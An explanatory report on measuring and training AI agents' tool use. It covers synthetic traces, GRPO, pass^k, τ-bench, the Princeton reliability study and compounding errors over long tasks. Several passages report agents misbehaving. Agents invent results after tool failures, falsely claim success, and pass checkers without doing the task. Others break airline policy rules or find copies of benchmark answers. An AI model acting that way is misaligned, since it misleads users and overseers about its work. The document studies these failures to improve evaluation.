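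The description is the model's only information about a tool, so an error in it can mislead even a model that reads it correctly. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 575 "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. They found contradictions in more than 64% of them. One skill listed two versions of the same software library. It was also described as sorting the data in a fixed order, but its script didn't do so.

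Fan and colleagues then gave three models tasks that depended on a faulty passage, with and without a repair. Repairing the passage raised the average task score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three nearly always read the faulty skill, but Haiku followed the error and failed in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek often ran into the problem and worked around it, which suggests that careless documentation will matter less as models improve. But a model can work around an error only if something visibly goes wrong. If the description of `check_availability` says that times are local when they are really in another time zone, every call will still succeed, even though patients will arrive at the wrong hour.

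### Making the missing training data

Books, websites and recordings contain more human language than anyone could read or hear in a lifetime. Records of people operating software are much scarcer, especially complete ones that include what the person wanted, each command, the system's reply and the correction after a mistake. Companies have some of these records in their logs, but the logs contain customers' details and seldom leave the company.

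Developers therefore make their own. The simplest product is a synthetic trace, an invented example of a request with the right tool calls and results:

1. A language model invents a request that suits a particular tool, or one that nearly does.
2. One or more models propose a call.
3. Software checks the call against the schema and runs it.
4. Another model judges whether the arguments follow from the request and whether the result answers it.
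5. Failed proposals go back, with the error messages, for another try.

Xu and colleagues made their test questions in essentially this way. Without the repeated tries, the share of proposals that passed fell from 39.7% to 11.1%.

A developer can then train a model on the surviving traces by next-token prediction, as with ordinary text. The model learns to imitate good calls but isn't shown bad ones. Preference optimisation uses both, pairing a right and a wrong response to the same request and adjusting the model to make the right one more probable relative to the wrong one. Ross and colleagues already had such pairs because When2Call is a multiple-choice test with wrong options. They found that preference optimisation improved models considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

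*PROOF-Gen* (2026) gives two small models' scores on BFCL's multi-turn conversations before and after training. Its method is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from examples that a stronger one has produced.

| Type of task | Gemma 4 E4B, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.2% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Long context | 15.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
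| A needed tool is missing | 0.0% | 15.6% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| A needed detail is missing | 17.8% | 21.7% | 24.4% | 20.6% |
| Overall | 12.5% | 19.7% | 23.6% | 25.5% |

Both models became much better at recognising that they lacked the right tool. Qwen got slightly worse at everything else, including the closely related skill of noticing that the user had left out a detail. The training seems to have taught Qwen to recognise a missing tool without teaching it more generally when to hold back.

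The smaller changes may be due to chance, because each type has only 60 tasks, although the scores are averages of three runs. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) ran the same model twice on 800 BFCL conversations under essentially the same conditions and found that between 22 and 147 of them switched between pass and fail. Qwen's 20-point gain on missing tools is too large and too stable to dismiss as chance.

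### Practice with a simulated caller

A fixed trace has no reply if the model asks Joanne a question that the trace doesn't contain. Developers therefore also build simulated environments, small working copies of a shop or a clinic with a database that software can reset after each attempt. A second language model plays the caller, with instructions much like the card that the Arena's participants receive. BFCL's longer tasks run in such environments, including a mock file system and a mock support-ticket service. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents over several turns, uses those tasks.

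With an environment, a model can learn by trial and error. This is reinforcement learning. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (the GRPO in that title), has the model attempt the same task several times. A checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the diary ends up right and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

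Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose the model tries to book Joanne's appointment eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. After many rounds on many tasks, the model more often does whatever separated the successes from the failures, such as checking Wednesday before booking.

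No human has to show the model how to make the booking, and it may find a route no human would have shown it. But if all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero (implementations treat the zero deviation as a special case) and the model learns nothing from the task. So developers need tasks the model can already do some of the time, which is one reason to start with synthetic traces.

### Whether scarce data explains the gap

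The shortage of records suggests that assistants speak more reliably than they act because they learned from trillions of examples of language and few of action.

This is convincing as an account of the past. It fits the tendency to announce an action without taking it, and the large gain on missing tools in *PROOF-Gen*, where a modest amount of the right data filled a very specific gap in knowledge.

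A shortage of human examples is a less convincing explanation for the present. In the Arena's December table, Gemini 3.8 Live completes about 95% of its tasks and the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live about 74%. The supply of human records can't have grown enough between the two versions to explain that gap. Developers can generate practice for any task that a program can check, so a shortage of human examples no longer limits progress on those tasks. Google may also have improved the model in other ways, and we can't separate these causes using the scores.

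General ability matters as well. Laskar and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on Confetti in writing. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 26.6%, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 70.7%. The two had broadly similar training material, so most of the difference probably comes from the larger model's better grasp of what the user wants.

Scarce data is a good explanation of why assistants learned to act later than they learned to talk, but it explains few of the mistakes that a strong model still makes in a single call. To work out which Wednesday a caller means, for example, a model has to understand language and dates, and more recordings of people clicking through calendar apps would help only a little. They would also help only a little when a request leaves something out.

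### What a checker can miss

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of examples but needs good checkers, because a model learns whatever the checker rewards. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a case where a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without running the return tool. The task's reference answer also left the database unchanged, so the checker passed the agent. In a test, this error makes one result wrong, but in training it would teach the model to transfer customers it could have helped.

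Checkers also reject correct answers. In another task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker accepted only $1,628, which included the flights the user was cancelling. *Forethought* (2026) also reports that BFCL penalises correct results that an agent reaches by another route. Its review may not be independent of the one by Vaghasiya and colleagues, because both used three experts and about 89 hours of their time.

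A checker that checks only the outcome also doesn't measure honesty. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that common benchmarks give the same score to an agent that invents a result after a tool fails and one that admits the failure, as long as both answers are wrong. A reward designed this way gives the truthful agent no advantage, so it could make an AI receptionist better at booking appointments without making it more truthful about bookings that fail.

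Advani found that having another language model read the conversation is a poor way to catch false claims of success. The study measured how often these judge models rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would score 50%. None of the five judges scored above 65% with any of the several sets of instructions tested, mainly because they took confident wording as evidence of success. A simple statistical program that learned from the words in the agents' messages reached 83%. A developer who used these judges to reward agents during training would risk teaching the agents to sound more confident.

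Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a stricter grading order. In their benchmark, a program first checks the facts, such as whether a calendar entry exists. A language model then judges only things like the wording of a confirmation, and it can't overrule a failed check. Over 420 attempts, this method agreed with human experts 95.5% of the time, and in all 19 disagreements it failed an attempt that the experts passed. In training, such an error can discourage a good solution, but it never rewards an agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

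## Succeeding every time rather than on average

The best voice systems in the Speech Agent Arena complete nearly 95% of their tasks, averaged over many callers and scenarios. Joanne wants to know whether the receptionist, if it books her check-up correctly this spring, will do so again in the autumn. She can't tell from the average, because two assistants with the same average can behave very differently when they repeat a task.

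### Three ways to count success

Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of completing a particular task. Pass@1 is the task success rate over single attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ separate attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tasks,

$$\text{pass@}1=\mathbb{E}[p],\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^k],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}[p^k]$$

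Nobody can observe $p$ directly, so a tester runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of those runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. The estimate is therefore

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If the receptionist makes the same booking correctly in six runs out of eight, its pass^4 on that task is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. Pass@4 for the same eight runs is 1, because any four of them include a success.

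Two imaginary agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B has a 0.8 chance of solving each task.

| | Single attempts (pass@1) | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.9997% | 16.8% |

Pass@k makes B look almost perfect. It is a sensible measure for writing code, where a developer can generate eight versions and keep one that passes the tests, but it works poorly for booking a dental appointment, where each failed attempt may leave a wrong entry in the diary.

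Most people would do better to rely on A. After a few weeks they would know which two tasks to do themselves, and could stop checking the other eight. With B they couldn't predict which tasks would fail, so they would have to check everything. A's advantage depends on repeated use, though. Someone who makes a single request, without knowing which tasks A can do, has the same 80% chance of success with either agent.

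A and B are also the two extremes. An agent with an average success rate of $m$ must have a pass^k between $m^k$ and $m$. Its pass^k is $m$ if it always succeeds or always fails on each task, and $m^k$ if it has the same chance of success on every task. Comparing a real agent's pass^k with these limits shows how closely it resembles A or B.

### τ-bench and its simulated customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for agents that deal with customers. It simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline's database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access it only through 13 tools, six of which change records.

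A policy document gives the agent its rules. For example, a customer can't change a basic economy ticket but can cancel it within 24 hours of booking. The tools enforce only some of the rules, and the agent has to apply the rest itself. The booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, although the correct number depends on the passenger's membership and cabin.

A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. One of the shop's customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief.

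τ-bench uses end-state grading, so the designers wrote each set of instructions to allow only one correct final database. In Mei's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass this check and still break the policy, for instance by making the return before Mei has agreed to it.

Every run uses the same starting database and customer aims, but both models word their messages differently each time. Repeated runs therefore test whether success depends on how the conversation happens to go.

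In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Its pass^8 in the shop was only about 25%. With an average of 61%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 2% to 61%, so GPT-4o was between A and B. It solved some tasks reliably, but much of its average came from tasks it solved only some of the time.

### Tasks with wrong answers

Those airline scores were too low because many of the tasks were faulty. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues identified errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests agents under standard conditions, describes the errors on its *Benchmark* page for the other 26 tasks. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for changes on dates that had already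 passed.

The faulty tasks lowered scores considerably. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1 lists scores of 72.3% on the 26 verified tasks and 49.6% on all 50, which implies about 25% on the faulty ones. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would fail many of those tasks every time. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, an older leaderboard of 2025 models, includes all 50 tasks and has a top score of 56%. Anyone who took that as the state of the art would have greatly underestimated agents' ability to handle airline bookings.

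Errors can also raise a score. HAL removed one agent from the same leaderboard because the examples in its instructions included tasks from the test.

A wrong answer key distorts measures of confidence and consistency as well as the success rate. If an agent solves a task, says it is confident and is marked wrong, it looks both incapable and overconfident. It may also look perfectly consistent, because it is marked wrong every time.

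### The Princeton reliability study

Repeated runs test only one kind of dependability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that in real use people also phrase the same request differently, and the services behind the tools sometimes fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader set of measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and scored them on four things:

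- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is.

The models attempted the 26 verified airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, a test in which an agent browses the web and works with files to find a short answer. The researchers planned to run every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. Results can still vary, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends partly on what else the server is processing.

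They concluded that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

An early preprint of the study made consistency look worse than it was. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the mistake. The formula was supposed to give 1 to a task that always had the same outcome, 0 to one that succeeded half the time, and something in between to the rest. But it used a correction meant for estimating a wider population from a small sample, and as a result every task with mixed outcomes got 0. The final version uses

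$$\text{outcome consistency}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\left(\frac{2c}{n}-1\right)^2\right]$$

with $c$ successes in $n$ runs of a task, as before. A task with four successes in five now scores 0.36 instead of 0.

The corrected results for three of the models come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. All scores below the first row run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

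| On the 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
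| Runs without a rule violation | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. An agent that always fails a task gets full marks for outcome consistency on it. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate reliability from ability, but a customer wants an agent that is consistently right.

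Pass^k measures how often a model succeeds in all k runs of a task, and we can estimate it from the published figures. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but the numbers for these three models fit three runs. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of 26 tasks). With three runs, a task scores 1 for consistency if the outcomes agree and 0.11 if they don't, so GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means it had mixed results on five tasks. To reach 62 successes, it must have completed 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs. The same arithmetic gives 12 or 13 tasks for GPT-5.2 and no more than three for Claude 3 Haiku.

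By this measure, reliability on the airline tasks has improved a lot, including in the four months between the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's average would allow a pass^3 anywhere from 50% to 79.5%. Its actual pass^3 is about 70%, so it resembles agent A more than agent B. But most of the tasks it fails at least once are ones it sometimes completes.

### Faults and rewordings

The perfect scores for tool faults are less impressive than they look. The researchers wrapped each tool in a program that made 20% of calls fail at first. In their published pseudocode, the same program then retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, and the agent receives an error only if every retry fails. Only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures.

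Rewording the requests hurt performance more. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The robustness score is the success rate on these versions divided by the rate on the originals, capped at 1. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the 15 agents' scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. Rewording therefore cut the median agent's success rate by nearly a fifth.

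Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's small set of tools limits how far an agent can go wrong after a misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading may lead it to start an entirely different search. An AI dental receptionist with six tools should benefit in the same way.

### Confidence and calibration

After each task, the researchers had the agent rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if these ratings match its results, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates 80. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success. This score improved more than most of the other measures, from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5.

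But a model's calibration can improve just because it succeeds more often, without it getting better at judging when it will fail. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would have a calibration score of 0.31 with Claude 3 Haiku's success rate, 0.70 with GPT-5.2's, and 0.90 with GPT-5.5's. Those are very close to the actual scores, so most of the improvement on the airline tasks could come from higher success rates. Rabanser and colleagues' plots fit this reading, since they show severe overconfidence in all the agents on these tasks, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models. On GAIA, the agents' confidence was more accurate, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

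Users benefit more if an agent is less confident about the tasks it has failed. To measure this, the study pairs every success with every failure and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the airline tasks, which is useful but far from a dependable warning. On GAIA, agents haven't clearly improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some recent models are worse at it. An assistant that relies on its confidence to decide when to ask the user would therefore often ask about the wrong tasks.

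### Breaking fewer rules

Rule-following improved a great deal. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The rules prohibited making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who pushed for exceptions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

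GPT-4o judged the violations and may have made errors. It also rated the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). GPT-5.5, the newer model, broke the rules far less often than Claude 3 Haiku, but its violations were almost as severe, averaging 0.6 compared with 0.7. The GPT-5.5 average is very rough because it comes from only about five runs with violations.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the other 1% would have an excellent average, even though the rare disasters matter most.

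### How far to trust the headline

The claim that reliability has barely improved depends heavily on how Rabanser and colleagues combined their measures. Overall reliability is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, each of which is built from smaller parts. Getting the same outcome every time counts for only a ninth of the total. Robustness to tool faults and to changed data formats counts for another two ninths, and those scores can hardly rise because nearly every model is already close to 1 on both. The researchers acknowledge that their choices are subjective and advise developers to look at the separate measures or choose their own weights. This is good advice, because the detailed results are more informative than the overall score.

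They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The airline set has only 26 tasks left, so a single task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. Removing the faulty tasks was still worth it, because the sound ones give a better estimate than the original 50, nearly half of which were faulty.

The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. For example, an audit of an earlier version found that the GAIA scaffold had made agents fail every task with an Excel file because of missing software. The scaffold had also left the correct answers in a folder that the agent could open, and many agents had found copies of the answers online. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version and plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code.

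Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because greater capability ensures it only at the limit, where an agent never fails. Such an agent is trivially consistent, but current agents are far from that limit, and two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

An average success rate of 80% guarantees a pass^8 of only 17%. At 95% the guarantee is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%. Greater ability therefore does eventually make an agent reliable, and the airline results suggest that this is already happening. But even at 95%, a company can't tell from the average whether a twentieth or a third of its customers' regular tasks will fail at least once in eight attempts.

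Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas wants different ones each time. That is a good reason to ignore the measure for brainstorming, but not for bookings.

### Whether inconsistency is special to action

If models were inconsistent only when they used tools, that would help explain why assistants speak more reliably than they act. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that require no tools. In one, the model sees a picture and has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

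The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout without making the task harder. The models answered every question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. This is a harsh measure, because a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family is right 96% of the time, but its score for that family drops to a third.

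The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was 18.6%.

So a model can be inconsistent even when it takes no actions. But a model with a 3% chance of error on every attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, and the best models averaged about 86%, so their errors must cluster in certain families. These models, too, are more like agent A than agent B.

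The results don't carry over directly to a receptionist. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a telephone receptionist doesn't have to look at anything. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of their earlier test models had got wrong, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce fewer mistakes.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people attempted the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and 90.8% of their answers were right. The best models scored higher on single attempts, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. No person answered the same question more than once, so the exam can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

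The Princeton results are also evidence against the idea that changing records is the main source of inconsistency. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.83 on the airline tasks, where it booked and cancelled flights, but only 0.60 on GAIA, where it only had to find an answer. GAIA's agents do use tools, and its questions may be harder. But if changing records were the main source of inconsistency, the airline score should have been lower than the GAIA score. The difference fits better with Rabanser and colleagues' suggestion that open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong.

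Action differs from speech in that a failed attempt is harder to retry. In every family of Humanity's First Exam, the five best models could get at least one answer right within 16 attempts, and anyone who doubts the number of mugs can ask again without losing anything. A second attempt at a booking may come too late, because another patient may have taken the right slot.

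## Long tasks: how errors accumulate and how they are repaired

Joanne's dental booking took four tool calls. If she asked an assistant to arrange a family trip, it might need twenty steps, from checking the school holidays to paying for the hotel. A simple argument suggests that an agent that makes even occasional mistakes will usually fail at errands like this:

1. The task needs $n$ steps, and all of them have to be right.
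2. Each step succeeds with the same chance, $p$.
3. A failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at another.
4. Nobody repairs a failed step.
5. So the whole task succeeds with chance $p^n$.

| Chance of success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

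The same formula can also be encouraging. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length $H$ at which an agent still succeeds with chance $s$:

$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task the agent can manage about ten times longer. Tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slow while agents are quickly becoming able to do longer ones.

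### Catching mistakes in time

The least realistic premise is that nobody repairs a failed step. Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. A step then stays wrong only if the agent makes an error, with chance $1-p$, and also misses it, with chance $1-r$. The chance that a step ends up right is

$$p'=1-(1-p)(1-r)$$

With $p=0.95$ and $r=0.8$, this is 0.99. Catching four errors in five raises the chance of completing Joanne's trip from 36% to 82%, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often.

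Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. But agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback.

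That matters because $r$ varies from error to error. If the assistant searches for flights in the wrong month, it will probably notice odd results, but a hotel booking for the wrong night goes through without a warning. The formula's result is also slightly too optimistic, because it leaves out cases where checking spoils a correct step.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined whether agents fail at a constant rate. Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured a task's length by the time it takes a human. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

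$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant failure rate also implies that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the one it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR's estimates were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the data, and took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

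People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but the graph also combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

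$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for the models, all of which were below 1, and about 0.37 for people. Agents would therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts, but worse on short ones.

The difference is large at high reliability. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person five hours, a constant failure rate implies that it would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about four minutes. With $k=0.6$, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and the task length it gives for 99% reliability is about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

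### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The failure rate may appear to fall during long tasks only because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.99 chance of success at every step, and half are hard, with a 0.8 chance. The agent completes about 51% of ten-step tasks. If the failure rate were the same at every step of every task, it would then complete 26% of twenty-step tasks, but it completes 41%. Its chance of success per step never changes within a task. It appears more reliable after the tenth step because most of the hard tasks have failed by then, so most of the remaining tasks are easy.

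Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's can occur whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or even rises. METR's data do contain a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

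When tasks differ in difficulty, raising the average $p$ to the power $n$ underestimates how many long tasks an agent will complete, just as it underestimated pass^k. Someone with a hard task can still expect to fail more often than the average suggests.

Zhao also used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to test whether the failure rate falls within individual tasks as the work proceeds. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that it does, and for the five leading models in METR's original data it appeared to rise. But these estimates assume that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

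### Errors that lead to more errors

If one mistake makes the next more likely, long tasks are harder than $p^n$ predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a list of many five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn, it receives one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total.

When the models had to answer without reasoning beforehand, nearly all of them got the first addition right. But within 15 turns, the chance that even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had answered every turn correctly fell below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

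To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. This makes sense for a system that learned to continue text, because a wrong sum is more likely to follow a page of wrong sums than a page of correct ones.

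Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. For the reasoning versions of Qwen3, accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer over a likely continuation, and because the software removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn more independently.

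Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested couldn't manage more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it repaired none of them, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than arranging a trip, and a model can in principle do parts of a long sum in parallel.

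A longer task can still make each step harder, even for a model that reasons. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. Some chains had 24 steps and others had 48, but the first 24 were identical. The model got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. This contradicts the assumption behind Zhao's estimates from METR's data, at least for this kind of task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same weakness on chains twice as long.

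Most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, which added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Developers could therefore split an errand at points where software can check the state. The assistant arranging Joanne's trip could confirm that the airline has her flights on record, then start the hotel search with a new, short set of instructions.

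*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared how well three kinds of curve fit data from 10,664 runs. The $p^n$ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failing abruptly. A user of such a model would get little warning from its good record on short tasks.

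### Losing an early instruction

Suppose Joanne starts by telling the assistant not to spend more than $200 a night on a hotel. Thirty tool calls later, the model still receives her instruction, along with thousands of words of flight times, hotel descriptions and error messages. The network gives some parts of this text more weight than others, and it may give her early instruction too little. The model may then choose a $240 room because it matches the more recent text well.

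If the text gets too long for the model, the scaffold has to drop or summarise the oldest parts. Her limit is lost if the summary leaves it out.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents make more errors as the text they are working from grows. They drift from their role and rules, and act on outdated information. An agent can start correctly and still make a wrong booking late in the task.

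The researchers' remedy includes repeating a short summary of the most important rules just before any action that changes something, keeping only the relevant parts of the earlier conversation, and asking the user for confirmation. Together, these measures raised the success of one model, Qwen3-Thinking, by about 11% on τ-bench's shop tasks.

### Small actions, big errors

The $p^n$ argument treats every step as equally important. Cuadron and colleagues tested this assumption on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They compared each run with a successful run of the same task and counted the extra and missing actions, separating those that change state from those that only read. They then estimated how much each extra or missing action reduced the odds of success.

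| Model | Airline: state-changing | Airline: reading | Shop: state-changing | Shop: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

A reduction in odds differs from a reduction in probability. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, one extra or missing state-changing action would reduce that chance to about 34%, and one extra or missing lookup would reduce it to about 79%. Three of the six lookup effects, including both of GPT-5's, were small enough to be due to random variation.

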